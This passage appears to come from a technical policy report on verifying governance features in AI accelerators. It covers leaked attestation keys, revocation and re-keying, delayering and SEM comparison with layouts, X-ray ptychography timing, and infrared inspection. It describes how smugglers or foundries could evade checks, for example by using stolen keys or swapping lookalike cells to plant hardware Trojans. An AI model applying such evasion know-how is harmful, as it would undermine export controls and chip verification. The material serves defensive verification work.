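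Replacing a stolen firmware-signing key is also difficult. Caliptra records revoked vendor keys in fuses, and CHIPS Alliance lists only four fuse bits for revoking conventional signing keys, so a vendor can retire very few of them. Someone also has to burn the fuse on every chip, and an owner who benefits from the stolen key has no reason to cooperate. The verifier would have to set a deadline and reject any chip whose fuse had not been burned by then.

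### A leak of 500 keys

Suppose a test house injects keys into 100,000 accelerators, and an employee copies 500 of the keys for a smuggler. Each key can authenticate only its own chip, so the smuggler needs those particular chips. If the 500 chips are distributed at random among buyers and the smuggler's front company buys 10,000 accelerators, about 50 of them will have a leaked key. The company can run those 50 in Shenzhen and still pass the location check. A corrupt distributor could steer all 500 to the company, enough to fill 62 eight-chip servers.

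| Measure | Investigators identify the 500 keys | Nobody notices the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Stops the forgeries, but 500 real chips can no longer prove anything | Does nothing |
| Key generation by two parties | The stolen numbers were never enough to forge a signature | Same |
| Re-keying at installation | Gives the 500 chips new keys | Also works, if the smuggler cannot interfere with registration |

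**Revocation** means telling verifiers which certificates to stop accepting. It does not affect the other 99,500 chips, but honest owners may hold some of the 500 whose keys were copied. At an assumed $30,000 each, those 500 chips are worth $15 million, and their owners could not use them wherever the law required attestation. If investigators knew only that the employee had handled 20,000 chips, they would have to revoke the certificates for all 20,000 or accept that one in 40 had a copied key. They should also doubt the figure of 500, since an employee who could copy that many keys could probably have copied more.

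A verifier that looks for leaks by checking whether two devices use the same key would catch only a careless smuggler, because the real accelerator in Shenzhen can avoid communicating with the verifier.

The verifier also needs a way to distribute the revocations. OpenTitan's designer can publish them through a register of devices. Caliptra has no general revocation service for the keys that chips create after delivery, so CHIPS Alliance advises owners to keep a list of the certificates they accept or to revoke a signing authority higher in the certificate chain. In this example, revoking the factory's authority could disqualify all 100,000 chips.

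**Key generation by two parties** has to be in place before the leak. The test house injects one random number into the chip, a second party adds another at a different site, and the chip combines them into its key. Someone who knows only one number cannot compute the key. If thieves independently stole a random 500 of each party's 100,000 numbers, they would have both numbers for only 2.5 chips on average (100,000 × 0.005 × 0.005). If one government controlled both parties, it could have both numbers for every chip. In case (b), the second number for an American chip should therefore come from China, encrypted so that the test house cannot read it.

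**Re-keying at installation** can protect a chip whose original secret has already leaked. Caliptra has fuses that can store 256 new secret bits, which the chip combines with its original secret to create a new key. A thief with only the original secret cannot compute the new key. Each fuse can be set only once, so a second-hand buyer may have none left to use.

During registration, the old key is the main evidence that the new one belongs to a real chip, so the smuggler could use a stolen old key to register a fake device. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners to use other evidence as well, and to make sure that nobody can interfere remotely. This advice protects an honest owner from a dishonest supplier, but the Malaysian cloud company in case (a) might be working with the smuggler. So someone the regulator trusts would have to be present, and the company must not choose or see the new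 bits, because anyone who had both them and the stolen secret could compute the new key.

The labour would be affordable. At eight chips per server, 100,000 accelerators fill 12,500 servers. At ten minutes per server, the work would take one inspector about 2,080 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, and the chips would be worth $3 billion.

### What the large companies do

Cloud companies face a similar problem when they buy chips. NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026) summarises a talk by Jeff Andersen of Google and Eric Eilertson of Microsoft at a NIST workshop on tracing chips on 27 January 2026. They said that cloud providers must verify that the secure hardware they deploy at scale is authentic, because customers rely on it to protect their data, and that providers cannot do this alone. The workshop agenda (NIST, 2026) lists AMD, Intel, Micron and Qualcomm on a later panel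 about opportunities and obstacles.

According to the design-software company Cadence, Google's Titan security chip generates its own identity key during manufacture, and Google registers the identity in a secure database elsewhere. Microsoft collects device identities while suppliers are making the silicon and protects them in a ledger, to keep rogue devices out of its data centres.

The companies are now trying to depend less on keys and certificates from the factory. Andersen and engineers from AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom are drafting a standard that lets a data-centre operator issue its own certificate when a chip arrives. The standard's main example is CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra. The operator has to trust the vendor's certificate when the chip arrives, but if the vendor's signing key is stolen later, chips the operator has already certified are not affected. Several parties can certify the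 same chip, including a tenant who rents it.

The draft is unfinished, but CHIPS Alliance (2026) expects the method to become part of SPDM 1.5, the next version of a common protocol for authenticating devices. It also lists an October 2026 talk by Microsoft engineers on refreshing a chip's identity without much fuse storage, which could ease Caliptra's limit on re-keying.

A regulator could use the same method to issue its own certificates. In case (a), if Nvidia's chips supported the standard, the Commerce Department could certify each accelerator when it was installed in Malaysia, and would need to rely on the factory's certificate only once. Japan or Brazil could try this with Huawei's chips in case (c), but Huawei might have designed the random-number generator to produce keys it could predict. Their certificates would provide little assurance until someone had examined the generator's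 circuitry.

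## Stripping chips layer by layer and comparing them with the design

The most direct way to find out what a foundry built is to take a chip apart and look. Laboratories already do this to trace manufacturing faults and gather evidence for patent cases. They remove the layers one at a time, a process called delayering, and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and can show details a few nanometres wide. Delayering destroys the chip, so a verifier can open only a sample and has to judge the other chips from it.

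### From a sealed package to a list of alarms

The laboratory first opens the package and takes out the compute silicon. In an accelerator, the silicon normally lies with its wiring towards the circuit board and its bare back towards the lid. The laboratory can reach the transistors from the back without going through the wiring.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues milled away most of the silicon from the back of their chips and dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide. This exposed the bottom layer, where the standard cells are. In the images, the insulation between transistors is grey, and the vias, small metal plugs that join one layer to the next, are bright dots. Most types of cell have their own pattern of dots.

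Chips made on newer processes need more delicate treatment. In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) thin the silicon to less than 5 micrometres and use the SEM to map its doped regions. They then remove the remaining silicon with a gas that stops at the insulation, and strip the wiring with a beam of argon ions. They use ultraviolet light from the surface to detect when the beam has reached the next layer. The gas also destroys the transistors, so an examiner who hasn't mapped the doping before using it needs another chip to do so.

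The microscope photographs each layer as a grid of overlapping tiles, which software then stitches together. Covering one square centimetre at 4 nanometres per pixel takes about a million ordinary SEM images, according to Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues in *Fast, Full Chip Image Stitching of Nanoscale Integrated Circuits*. Circuits are hard to stitch because their patterns repeat. Stitching software normally matches distinctive points where two images overlap, but images of identical parallel wires can line up equally well in many positions. Zhang and colleagues take matching points from all over the overlap, then adjust hundreds or thousands of tiles together to reduce the total error.

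Next, the examiner lines up the stitched picture with the layout file. A picture taken from the back is a mirror image of the layout, and stitching distorts it slightly. The guide to *ChipSuite*, Puschner's software from the 2023 study, tells users to mark the corners of the chip, let the software stretch the layout to fit, and correct the remaining errors by hand. It advises against spending more than a day on fine-tuning.

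The software can then cut out the picture of every cell and compare it with what the layout shows there. For a filler cell, it checks for vias, because a filler has essentially nothing in it. For a working cell, it compares the picture with a reference picture of another cell with the same label. If two types of cell look too alike to tell apart from whole pictures, it compares only the vias.

Finally, a person looks at every cell the software has flagged and decides whether it really differs from the design. Dirt causes many of the false alarms. On a 28-nanometre chip, one speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, as Puschner says in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. A Trojan could be underneath, so the examiner should count hidden cells as unchecked and look at the same place on another chip.

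### A blind test on four chips

The 2023 study is still the natural baseline for this method because the team published its images and software, and others have reused them. The team used four chips that Thorben Moos had designed during his doctoral research, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files instead. The comparison works the same way whether the chip or the file has been changed. The other researchers then looked for differences between the files and the chips without knowing where Moos had made his changes.

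Moos made ten changes to each design. In four places, the chip had a working cell where the altered file showed filler, as if a foundry had added logic. In the other six, the chip had a different working cell from the one in the file. One slide from the team's talk reverses these numbers, but the talk's results table agrees with the description of the published data, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*.

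| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
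| Running the comparison | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.41 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. Puschner and colleagues attribute 161 of them to dust or debris.

This is a good result for a university laboratory, but a real inspection would be harder. Moos placed the changes at random, whereas a foundry would choose replacements that look like the original. The team also examined only the bottom layer, so the test does not show whether they would have noticed a rerouted wire. On the other hand, Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, said that working in a clean room with an electron microscope designed specifically for imaging chips would raise the detection rate.

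Becker told the trade fair COMPAMED that the procedure is worthwhile only if somebody already suspects a chip, and that a better microscope would cost several million dollars or euros. That advice makes sense for a company buying ordinary chips. But a regulator who relies on a feature in 100,000 accelerators worth $3 billion can afford the microscope, and should check chips even without a suspicion, because a well-made Trojan may never cause one.

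### Cells that look alike

Three members of the 2023 team later helped test whether sharper images would have prevented the misses. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reanalyzes the same images using the positions of the vias. For each type of cell, the researchers aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removed dust and noise and left a clean reference pattern.

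They then scored how alike two patterns are by dividing the number of vias that line up by the total number, so identical patterns score 1. In their example, two versions of an OR gate have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, which gives a score of 12/16 = 0.75.

To look for Trojans, the software compares each cell with the reference for its labeled type and with the references for other types. It raises an alarm only if another type fits clearly better. A speck of dust that looks like a via makes the cell fit every type a little worse, so it seldom causes a false alarm.

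The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first study had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometres. At 65 nanometres they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because bright flecks in those images looked like vias. The older method handled the flecks well, so an examiner should run both. Neither method needs much computing power. The new analysis of the 28-nanometre chip took a little over a day on a laptop, including two to four hours of manual checking.

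Six replaced cells at 28 nanometres are too few to show that the method is reliable. Even a method that missed 39 percent of replacements would have about a 5 percent chance of finding all six.

The researchers also compared every pair of cell types that have the same width but do different jobs, since a foundry could exchange these without moving anything else. In all four cell libraries, some pairs were indistinguishable or nearly so:

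| Process | Pairs with identical via patterns | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | An XOR gate and its inverse, XNOR |
| 65 nm | None, but two pairs score 0.97 | XOR and XNOR gates |
| 40 nm | 1 | A cell that fixes a wire at 1 and a cell that fixes it at 0 |
| 28 nm | 5 | Four pairs of inverters and buffers, and one of XOR and XNOR gates |

In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter reverses it. The researchers showed, using layouts they never manufactured, that swapping a few lookalike cells could disable a processor's protection against unauthorised access.

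A better microscope would reduce noise, but it cannot distinguish two cells by their vias if the vias are in the same places. The average similarity between cell types was also higher at 28 nanometres (0.5) than on the older processes (0.35 to 0.37). The researchers expect even more lookalikes on newer processes, which is plausible because cells become more regular as they shrink. But the evidence comes from only one library per process, and none of the processes was as advanced as those used for AI chips.

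This makes it hard to assign delayering a single sensitivity, the probability that examining a tampered chip reveals the tampering. An intruder who alters a layout file without studying the cell library will probably choose a replacement cell that looks different from the original. The foundry, however, often supplies the library and can easily work out which cells look alike. If it uses only perfect lookalikes, the sensitivity of via images is close to zero, unless the designer has prepared for the inspection.

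### Leaving lookalike cells out of the design

The designer can prepare by not using cells that look identical to others. If a layout contains an inverter that looks exactly like a buffer, the foundry can substitute the buffer and the examiner will still see what the layout predicts. If the designer leaves out both cells, the foundry can still insert the buffer from its library, but the examiner will expect a different pattern of vias there.

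Leaving out only one cell of each pair would not work. If the layout still contained the inverter, the foundry could replace it with the buffer, even though the buffer appears nowhere in the design.

Design software already has a setting that forbids particular cells. The researchers tried it on a small processor in the 28-nanometre library. The five identical pairs in that library involve nine cell types with eight variants each, so they forbade 72 cells. The software built the same logic from other cells. The processor's area grew by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent, and its timing worsened by 0.047 percent. This probably adds less overhead than any other protection for a governance feature that anyone has tested, and the designer has to analyse each library only once.

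The designer can find the lookalikes from the library's own design data, without opening a chip. At a minimum, the designer should leave out the identical pairs. The next five pairs in the 28-nanometre library all score 0.99, which means their patterns hardly differ. The new method separated these pairs much more reliably than the identical ones, but only because it located the vias accurately. For a security block, the designer should leave out these near-identical pairs too if the software can still build the circuit. A foundry could solve the problem for all its customers by giving every type of cell a clearly different via pattern.

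In case (a), the Commerce Department could require Nvidia to keep lookalike cells out of its next security block. In case (b), the two governments could write the same rule into their agreement, and examiners could check the labels in the layout file to confirm that it contains no forbidden cells. The rule would not help with accelerators already in use, whose layouts probably contain many of these cells.

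### How long the imaging takes

Puschner and colleagues took 36 hours to image 0.962 square millimetres at 28 nanometres, or about 37 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need about 30,500 hours, or 3.5 years, to image a single layer of the H100's 814 square millimetres of compute silicon. Blackwell, which has two compute chips, would take about twice as long. A security block of one square millimetre would take less than two days.

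Both figures are too low for a current chip because its details are finer. The closest wires are about 90 nanometres apart on a 28-nanometre process and about 30 on a leading one, so an equally clear picture needs about nine times as many pixels. At the same speed, a single-beam microscope would take 31 years to image one layer of the H100 and two weeks to image one layer of the security block.

Microscopes with many beams are far faster. ZEISS makes one with 91 beams and says it can image a square centimetre in about three hours, with pixels 3.5 nanometres wide. That is one day for a layer of the H100. The finest wires would be only about four pixels across, which may be too few to recognise a small change. With pixels 1 nanometre wide, and the same number of pixels per second, the layer would take 12 days:

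| One layer, one microscope | Security block (1 mm²) | H100 silicon (814 mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Single beam, at the 2023 rate | 37 hours | 3.5 years |
| Single beam, nine times the pixels | 14 days | 31 years |
| 91 beams, 3.5-nanometre pixels | 2 minutes | 24 hours |
| 91 beams, 1-nanometre pixels | 22 minutes | 12 days |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes the microscope can produce a sharp image at that scale without slowing down. Microscopes can also use more beams. Nickell and Zeidler (2019), in *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope*, captured a 1.7-billion-pixel image of part of a delayered graphics processor in 0.6 seconds. At that speed, imaging a layer of the H100 with 3.5-nanometre pixels would take about six and a half hours, plus the time to move the sample between pictures.

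To compare the wiring as well as the cells, the examiner has to image every layer. A chip can have up to 100 layers, according to a figure Baker and colleagues quote from ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Imaging 100 layers of an H100 at 3.5 nanometres per pixel would take the 91-beam microscope more than three months. The upper layers have much thicker wires and need fewer pixels, so the actual time should be shorter. Imaging 100 layers of the security block alone would take about three hours, and preparing the chip would probably take longer than that.

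Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the work by doing parts of it in parallel. A laboratory could use more beams, image several chips side by side, or strip each chip to a different layer so that all the layers are ready at the same time. With 100 layers and accelerators at $30,000 each, the last option would use up $3 million worth of chips for one complete set of images. It would also need many microscopes to save much imaging time.

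A laboratory that examines each layer on a different chip can miss a change made to only some of the chips. Suppose a foundry altered one chip in ten and the change is visible on only one layer. The laboratory opens 100 chips but looks at that layer on just one of them, so it has a 10 percent chance of seeing the change. The shortcut works well if the foundry altered the main set of masks, because every chip then has the same change.

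Checking a whole accelerator would also produce many false alarms. At 28 nanometres, the newer method for replaced cells and the older one for added cells together produced 108 on less than a square millimetre. At the same rate per square millimetre, an H100 would produce about 91,000, and the real number would probably be several times higher because the H100 packs more cells into each square millimetre. Reviewing even 91,000 at ten seconds each would take one person more than six working weeks. The same person could check a security block in a few hours.

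For now, a verifier can realistically delayer the security block and the circuits that carry out its decisions on every chip in a sample. A government with several multi-beam microscopes could image a complete accelerator, but this makes sense only as an occasional check.

### Connecting the layout to the logic

A backdoor may already be in the layout file, so the verifier also needs to show that the layout implements the logic in the designer's code.

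In one method, circuit extraction, software identifies every cell in the layout and follows the wires between them to produce a netlist, a list of gates and their connections. Other software then compares this netlist with one generated from the designer's code. It pairs the storage cells in the two circuits and tries to prove that the logic feeding each pair gives the same result for every possible input. Chip designers routinely run such checks on their own work, but the proofs get harder as the circuit grows, which is another reason to start with the security block.

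The verifier can also rerun the design software on the designer's code and check whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues point out, however, that the software may give a different result each time. They also cite an Amazon figure that designing a single modern chip can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. A small block would need much less computing power. The verifier should use its own copy of the software, because if the designer's copy is corrupted, it could add the same flaw both times.

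Circuit extraction can overlook parts that are not logic gates. A Trojan might use a small capacitor that slowly stores charge, and software that looks only for gates could leave it out of the netlist. The examiner has to account for every shape in the layout, including those with no digital function. Baker and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that delayering a limited area can reveal even this kind of Trojan. But they list matching a scanned layout to the designer's code as an open research problem, so a verifier should not expect to buy a finished tool.

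Even a perfect match between layout and code does not show that the code is safe, so in cases (b) and (c) the verifier still has to review the code for backdoors.

### What a match leaves open and what the designer has to disclose

If every layer matches the design, the foundry put the right cells and wires in the right places on that chip, as far as the images can show. The examination destroys the chip, so linking it to the chips in a data centre takes separate evidence from the production line.

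The biggest gap in the images is that they can miss changes in doping. The early SEM step that DiBattista and colleagues describe shows where the main doped regions lie and helps to tell the two types of transistor apart, but a foundry could alter the doping more subtly without moving those regions. Although some SEM techniques can reveal differences in doping, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* warns that getting good images this way across a whole chip would be costly and difficult. Imaging one square millimetre would be much easier. Inspectors should start with the random-number generator, because small changes to its transistors could make the chip's keys guessable.

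Baker and colleagues note that malicious firmware that measures itself can report a false fingerprint. The examiner should therefore also photograph the memory that holds the first start-up code, if the masks fix its contents.

How much the designer has to disclose depends on what the verifier wants to check:

| What the verifier wants to check | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Each cell is the type the layout says | The outline of every cell, with a code name for its type |
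| Each type of cell does its stated job | The internal geometry of each type, which may belong to the foundry |
| The wiring is correct | The full layout of every layer |
| The layout carries out the intended logic | The netlist and the designer's code |
| The design contains no backdoor | The code, its documentation and any licensed blocks |

The design files that the 2023 team published contain only cell outlines and anonymous labels, yet other researchers could use them to find all the replaced cells. A regulator could therefore do the first check with a file that contains very little information about how the chip works.

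With only anonymous labels, however, the examiner would miss a change that the foundry made identically to every copy of a cell, because the reference pattern for each type comes from the chip itself. To rule this out, the examiner needs the cell geometry from the library, which the foundry may treat as a trade secret. In case (a), the Commerce Department may therefore need TSMC's permission as well as Nvidia's files.

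The layout the designer sent will not match the chip exactly, because the foundry adds dummy shapes before printing. The examiner needs the foundry's final version or a clear rule for recognising those shapes. The simplest rule is that a dummy shape must not touch any working wire.

Designers will object to handing over full layouts. Baker and colleagues think the loss may be smaller than it looks, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. More fundamentally, a laboratory that has imaged every layer of a chip can reconstruct the layout without the design file, so anyone who can buy an accelerator and pay for the work can already learn its geometry. The code and documentation are more sensitive because they explain what the circuits are for.

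In case (b), the US and Chinese governments could limit the exposure by disclosing only the files for their security blocks and the circuits that act on the blocks' outputs. Technicians from both sides could cut those areas out of the silicon and destroy the rest before imaging began. Each government could then check the feature while seeing very little of the other's compute circuits.

In case (c), Japan or Brazil could buy a Huawei accelerator and delayer it without anyone's permission. But if Huawei disclosed nothing, their examiners would have no layout to compare it with. They could extract the circuit and try to work out what each part does, but this is slow even for a small block. They would also have to recognise a deliberate weakness without knowing what the designer claimed to have built.

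## Examining chips with X-rays, infrared light and electrical tests

Other methods do less damage than delayering, and some are quick enough to use on every chip a plant makes. They differ greatly in the size of the change they can detect, and some compare the chip with a reference that the verifier may be unable to get.

### Making an image without a lens

X-rays pass through silicon and copper much more easily than electrons do, so they can show a chip's inner layers without anyone removing the outer ones. But no X-ray lens is sharp enough to show a transistor. Ptychography replaces the lens with computation, and *New X-ray world record*, from the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), calls it a virtual lens. Researchers have done most of the leading X-ray work on chips at PSI's Swiss Light Source.

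The Swiss Light Source is a synchrotron, a large ring in which magnets bend a beam of electrons moving at almost the speed of light. The bending makes the electrons give off bright X-rays whose waves are in step. Researchers aim a spot of these X-rays, often a micrometre or two wide, at the chip. Copper and silicon shift the waves by different amounts, so the waves leave the chip out of step and interfere with each other. A detector several metres away records the resulting pattern of bright and dark patches.

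The detector records only brightness. It loses the phase, which is how far out of step the waves were, and many different structures could produce the same brightness. Researchers recover the phase by moving the sample in steps smaller than the spot, so that neighbouring patterns cover partly the same piece of chip. If *P* describes the beam, *T* the effect of the chip on the waves, and **t**<sub>*j*</sub> the position at step *j*, the brightness at that step is

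*I*<sub>*j*</sub> = |*F*[*P*(**x** − **t**<sub>*j*</sub>) *T*(**x**)]|²

where *F* is the Fourier transform, which converts the wave leaving the chip into the pattern far away. A computer guesses *P* and *T*, calculates the patterns they would produce, and adjusts both until the calculated patterns match the measured ones. The overlaps rule out nearly all the wrong answers.

This gives a flat picture with all the chip's layers on top of one another. To separate them, the researchers turn the sample, repeat the scan at hundreds of angles and combine the views, as a hospital CT scanner does. At the German laboratory DESY, Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (*BeST*, 2026) recorded 2,116 patterns at each of 240 angles, just over half a million in total, for one small region.

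### A cut-out pillar or a flat chip

Tomography, the method behind CT scans, works best when the beam can pass through the sample from all sides. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) puts the penetration depth at the Swiss source at about 30 micrometres, while a chip may be 10 millimetres wide, so the chip is opaque when seen edge-on. Even at less extreme angles, the beam has more material to cross. At an angle *α* from the perpendicular, it crosses *t*/cos *α* of a chip of thickness *t*, which is nearly six times *t* at 80 degrees. For their early work, Levi and Aeppli's team bought an Intel processor for about $50 and cut out a pillar 10 micrometres wide. The X-rays did the pillar no obvious harm, but cutting it out had already ruined the processor.

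Laminography does not require cutting the chip. The chip lies flat on a tilted stage and turns about an axis perpendicular to its surface. *LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) describes an instrument with that axis 61 degrees from the beam. In every view, the beam therefore passes through the same thickness of material, about twice the chip's own. The instrument can cover an area 12 millimetres square by joining smaller scans, so researchers can take a coarse overview and then zoom in on any part of it. However, the beam cannot pass through the chip from certain directions, so vertical detail is poorer.

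Even "non-destructive" imaging can require physically altering the chip. In *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2019) imaged an unpackaged chip after polishing its silicon down to 20 micrometres. A finished accelerator would need similar treatment, and nobody would put it back in a server afterwards.

That chip came from a 16-nanometre process. Levi and Aeppli report that imaging a square 0.3 millimetres across took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nanometres, and imaging a region only 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours at 19 nanometres. The team also inserted a small flaw into the design file for the lowest layer of wiring and compared the file with the image. The mismatch was immediately obvious, but the people looking for it had inserted it themselves. Nobody appears to have published a blind test of X-ray imaging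 like the one Puschner and colleagues ran with an electron microscope.

### The 4-nanometre record

Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2024) achieved the best resolution so far, 4 nanometres, in *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*. They imaged part of a commercial chip made on a 7-nanometre process and could study individual transistors. They collected 14,000 resolution elements a second, 170 times the earlier rate. Each element, the smallest block the image can distinguish, was a cube 4 nanometres on a side.

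Resolution at PSI had been stuck near 15 nanometres since 2017, and the team did not know why. Shorter exposures then produced sharper patterns, which led them to find that the X-ray beam was wobbling slightly and blurring long exposures. So they used a faster detector to take many short exposures at each point, grouped the ones in which the beam was in the same place, and added up each group.

The team used a focused ion beam to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across from the chip. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), collecting the data for the image took 40 hours. At 14,000 elements a second, that gives 2 billion elements, which would fill a cube about 5 micrometres on a side, so the published figures are consistent.

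This kind of X-ray image could distinguish the lookalike cells that delayering can confuse. At a resolution of 4 nanometres, it also shows the wires inside each cell, which should be enough to tell an inverter from a buffer. The examiner compares the image with the layout file and the cell library, and does not need a golden chip, meaning one known to be free of tampering. Altered doping would probably still escape detection, because X-ray images depend on electron density, which the added atoms hardly change.

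### How long a security block would take

If the transistors and wiring in the same one-square-millimetre security block are 10 micrometres deep, they occupy a volume of 10<sup>16</sup> cubic nanometres. Each element takes up 4³ = 64 cubic nanometres, so the block holds about 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> of them. At 14,000 elements a second, the scan would take 1.1 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or roughly 350 years.

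Coarser resolution makes scans much faster, because doubling the width of each volume element cuts the number of elements by a factor of eight. A brighter source also speeds up scanning, in proportion to the useful X-rays it delivers. Physics Today reported that the upgrade of the Swiss source could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour. Levi and Aeppli hope that brighter sources and better optics will eventually bring a 10,000-fold gain.

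| Resolution | At the 2024 rate | 40 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 350 years | 9 years | 4 months |
| 10 nm | 23 years | 7 months | 8 days |
| 20 nm | 2.8 years | 26 days | 25 hours |

These times are for one square millimetre. The finest wires are about 30 nanometres apart, so a verifier would want a resolution of roughly 10 nanometres for the lowest layers, but could accept 20 nanometres or coarser for the higher ones.

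The calculation assumes that a scan covers the same number of elements per second at every resolution, which is too pessimistic for coarse scans. As a rule of thumb, the X-ray exposure needed rises with the fourth power of how fine the resolution is, not the third. Levi and Aeppli's forecast fits this rule. They expect 10,000 times the flux to give 2-nanometre resolution in less time than 19 nanometres takes now, and the rule requires about 8,100 times the exposure, or (19/2)⁴. Under this rule, the 20-nanometre scan at the 2024 rate would take about seven months instead of 2.8 years.

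Other assumptions are too optimistic. Aidukas and colleagues measured their rate on a tiny pillar. A flat chip puts more material in the beam's path, and the stage has to move between regions. At 19 nanometres, the 2019 laminography scan would have taken about five and a half years to cover a square millimetre. The table is also based on nonstop scanning, but scientists from many fields compete for time on a synchrotron. Scanning only the bottom micrometre, where the smallest features are, would not save much time because the beam still has to pass through everything above it.

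A 91-beam electron microscope could image all the layers of the same block in a few hours, plus the time to strip them. X-rays make more sense for a much smaller target. Imaging a random-number generator 50 micrometres square at 10-nanometre resolution would take about three weeks at the 2024 rate, or half a day with an X-ray source that made imaging 40 times faster.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

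The Swiss Light Source shut down for its upgrade in September 2023. Paul Scherrer Institute expects up to a thousandfold gain in brilliance, a measure of how many X-rays the source concentrates in a narrow beam, but only at some beamlines (experimental stations). The beamline used for ptychography has a new optical design, and *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes a fast shutter built to cope with the extra X-ray power. But the beamline was still not fully working in July 2026. The institute had postponed installing the mirrors and listed the flux as "t.b.d.", so nobody yet knows which column of the table applies.

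Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), who set the record, say in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that their method is too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. They propose using the flat, layered structure of chips to scan faster and with a lower X-ray dose. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* also shortens the scan, by using what is known about how chips normally look. That seems risky for finding Trojans, because software that fills in missing data with typical circuitry might show a normal circuit where there is a malicious one. Such methods should be tested on altered chips before a verifier uses them.

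Processing the data is slow too. Gruen and colleagues scanned a 40-nanometre microcontroller whose silicon had been thinned from the back. The usual method, which reconstructs each view separately and then combines them, gave an image too streaky to use because of small errors in the scan positions. Their software instead fits one three-dimensional model to all the views at once, and it recovered the wiring, with selected edges sharp to about 23 nanometres. Processing a region 42 micrometres square took 35 hours on one Nvidia H200. A square millimetre contains about 560 such regions, so processing it would take nearly 20,000 GPU-hours. A government could easily afford that, and the regions can be processed in parallel.

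Laboratory X-ray instruments don't need a synchrotron, but their images are much coarser. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes one at NIST built around an electron microscope. Its electron beam strikes a thin platinum film on the back of the chip, and the film gives off X-rays that pass through the circuit to a detector. The instrument resolved details of 75 to 80 nanometres on a 130-nanometre chip. Imaging a region of about 1,200 cubic micrometres took just over 10 hours, and the paper's analysis suggests that two hours would have been enough. The same region took about 240 hours with the previous detector.

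The NIST team had to thin the chip to six circuit layers and less than 9 micrometres of silicon, so this method also destroys the chip. Commercial laboratory tools typically resolve features of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. None of these instruments can show the fine wiring of an AI accelerator, though they could reveal a large extra structure or a change in the packaging.

Anthony Levi is more optimistic. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits with a record 4nm* (2024), he says that with a few upgrades there is "no real barrier" to offering chip imaging as a service at resolutions finer than a nanometre. That may be right for small samples, but imaging a whole H100 at even 20 nanometres would take more than two years on a source 1,000 times faster.

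### Looking through the back with infrared light

Silicon is opaque to visible light but lets near-infrared light through. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer, wanted ordinary users to be able to check a chip inside a finished product. bunniestudios' *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* lists requirements for this, including low cost and leaving the chip soldered in place. Huang (2023) shines light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres onto the back of the chip and photographs it with a slightly modified digital camera.

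An infrared microscope cannot easily separate details smaller than half the wavelength of its light, or about half a micrometre. A square that wide on an H100 holds around 25 transistors. An infrared picture can show the outlines of memory arrays and other large blocks, which would reveal a fake chip or an extra processor, but it would not show a few added gates, a replaced cell or altered doping. The inspector can compare the picture with a floor plan from the layout file and so does not need a golden chip.

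Huang's method is most useful combined with the chip's self-tests. A tampered chip could pass those tests by diverting them to a clean copy of the circuit while an altered copy handled normal operation. The infrared image would show the second copy because it takes up space on the chip.

The startup Baochip (2025) has packaged a chip so that buyers can inspect it with infrared light, and a separate security chip for accelerators could be packaged the same way. The accelerator itself is harder to inspect because the inspector first has to remove the cooler and any lid. If each picture covered one square millimetre and took two seconds, photographing an H100 would then take under half an hour. Power wiring on the back of the silicon will block the view in some newer chips, such as those made with Intel's 18A process. Infrared inspection may therefore work on today's accelerators from TSMC but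 fail on later ones that Intel makes in Arizona.

### Testing how the chip behaves

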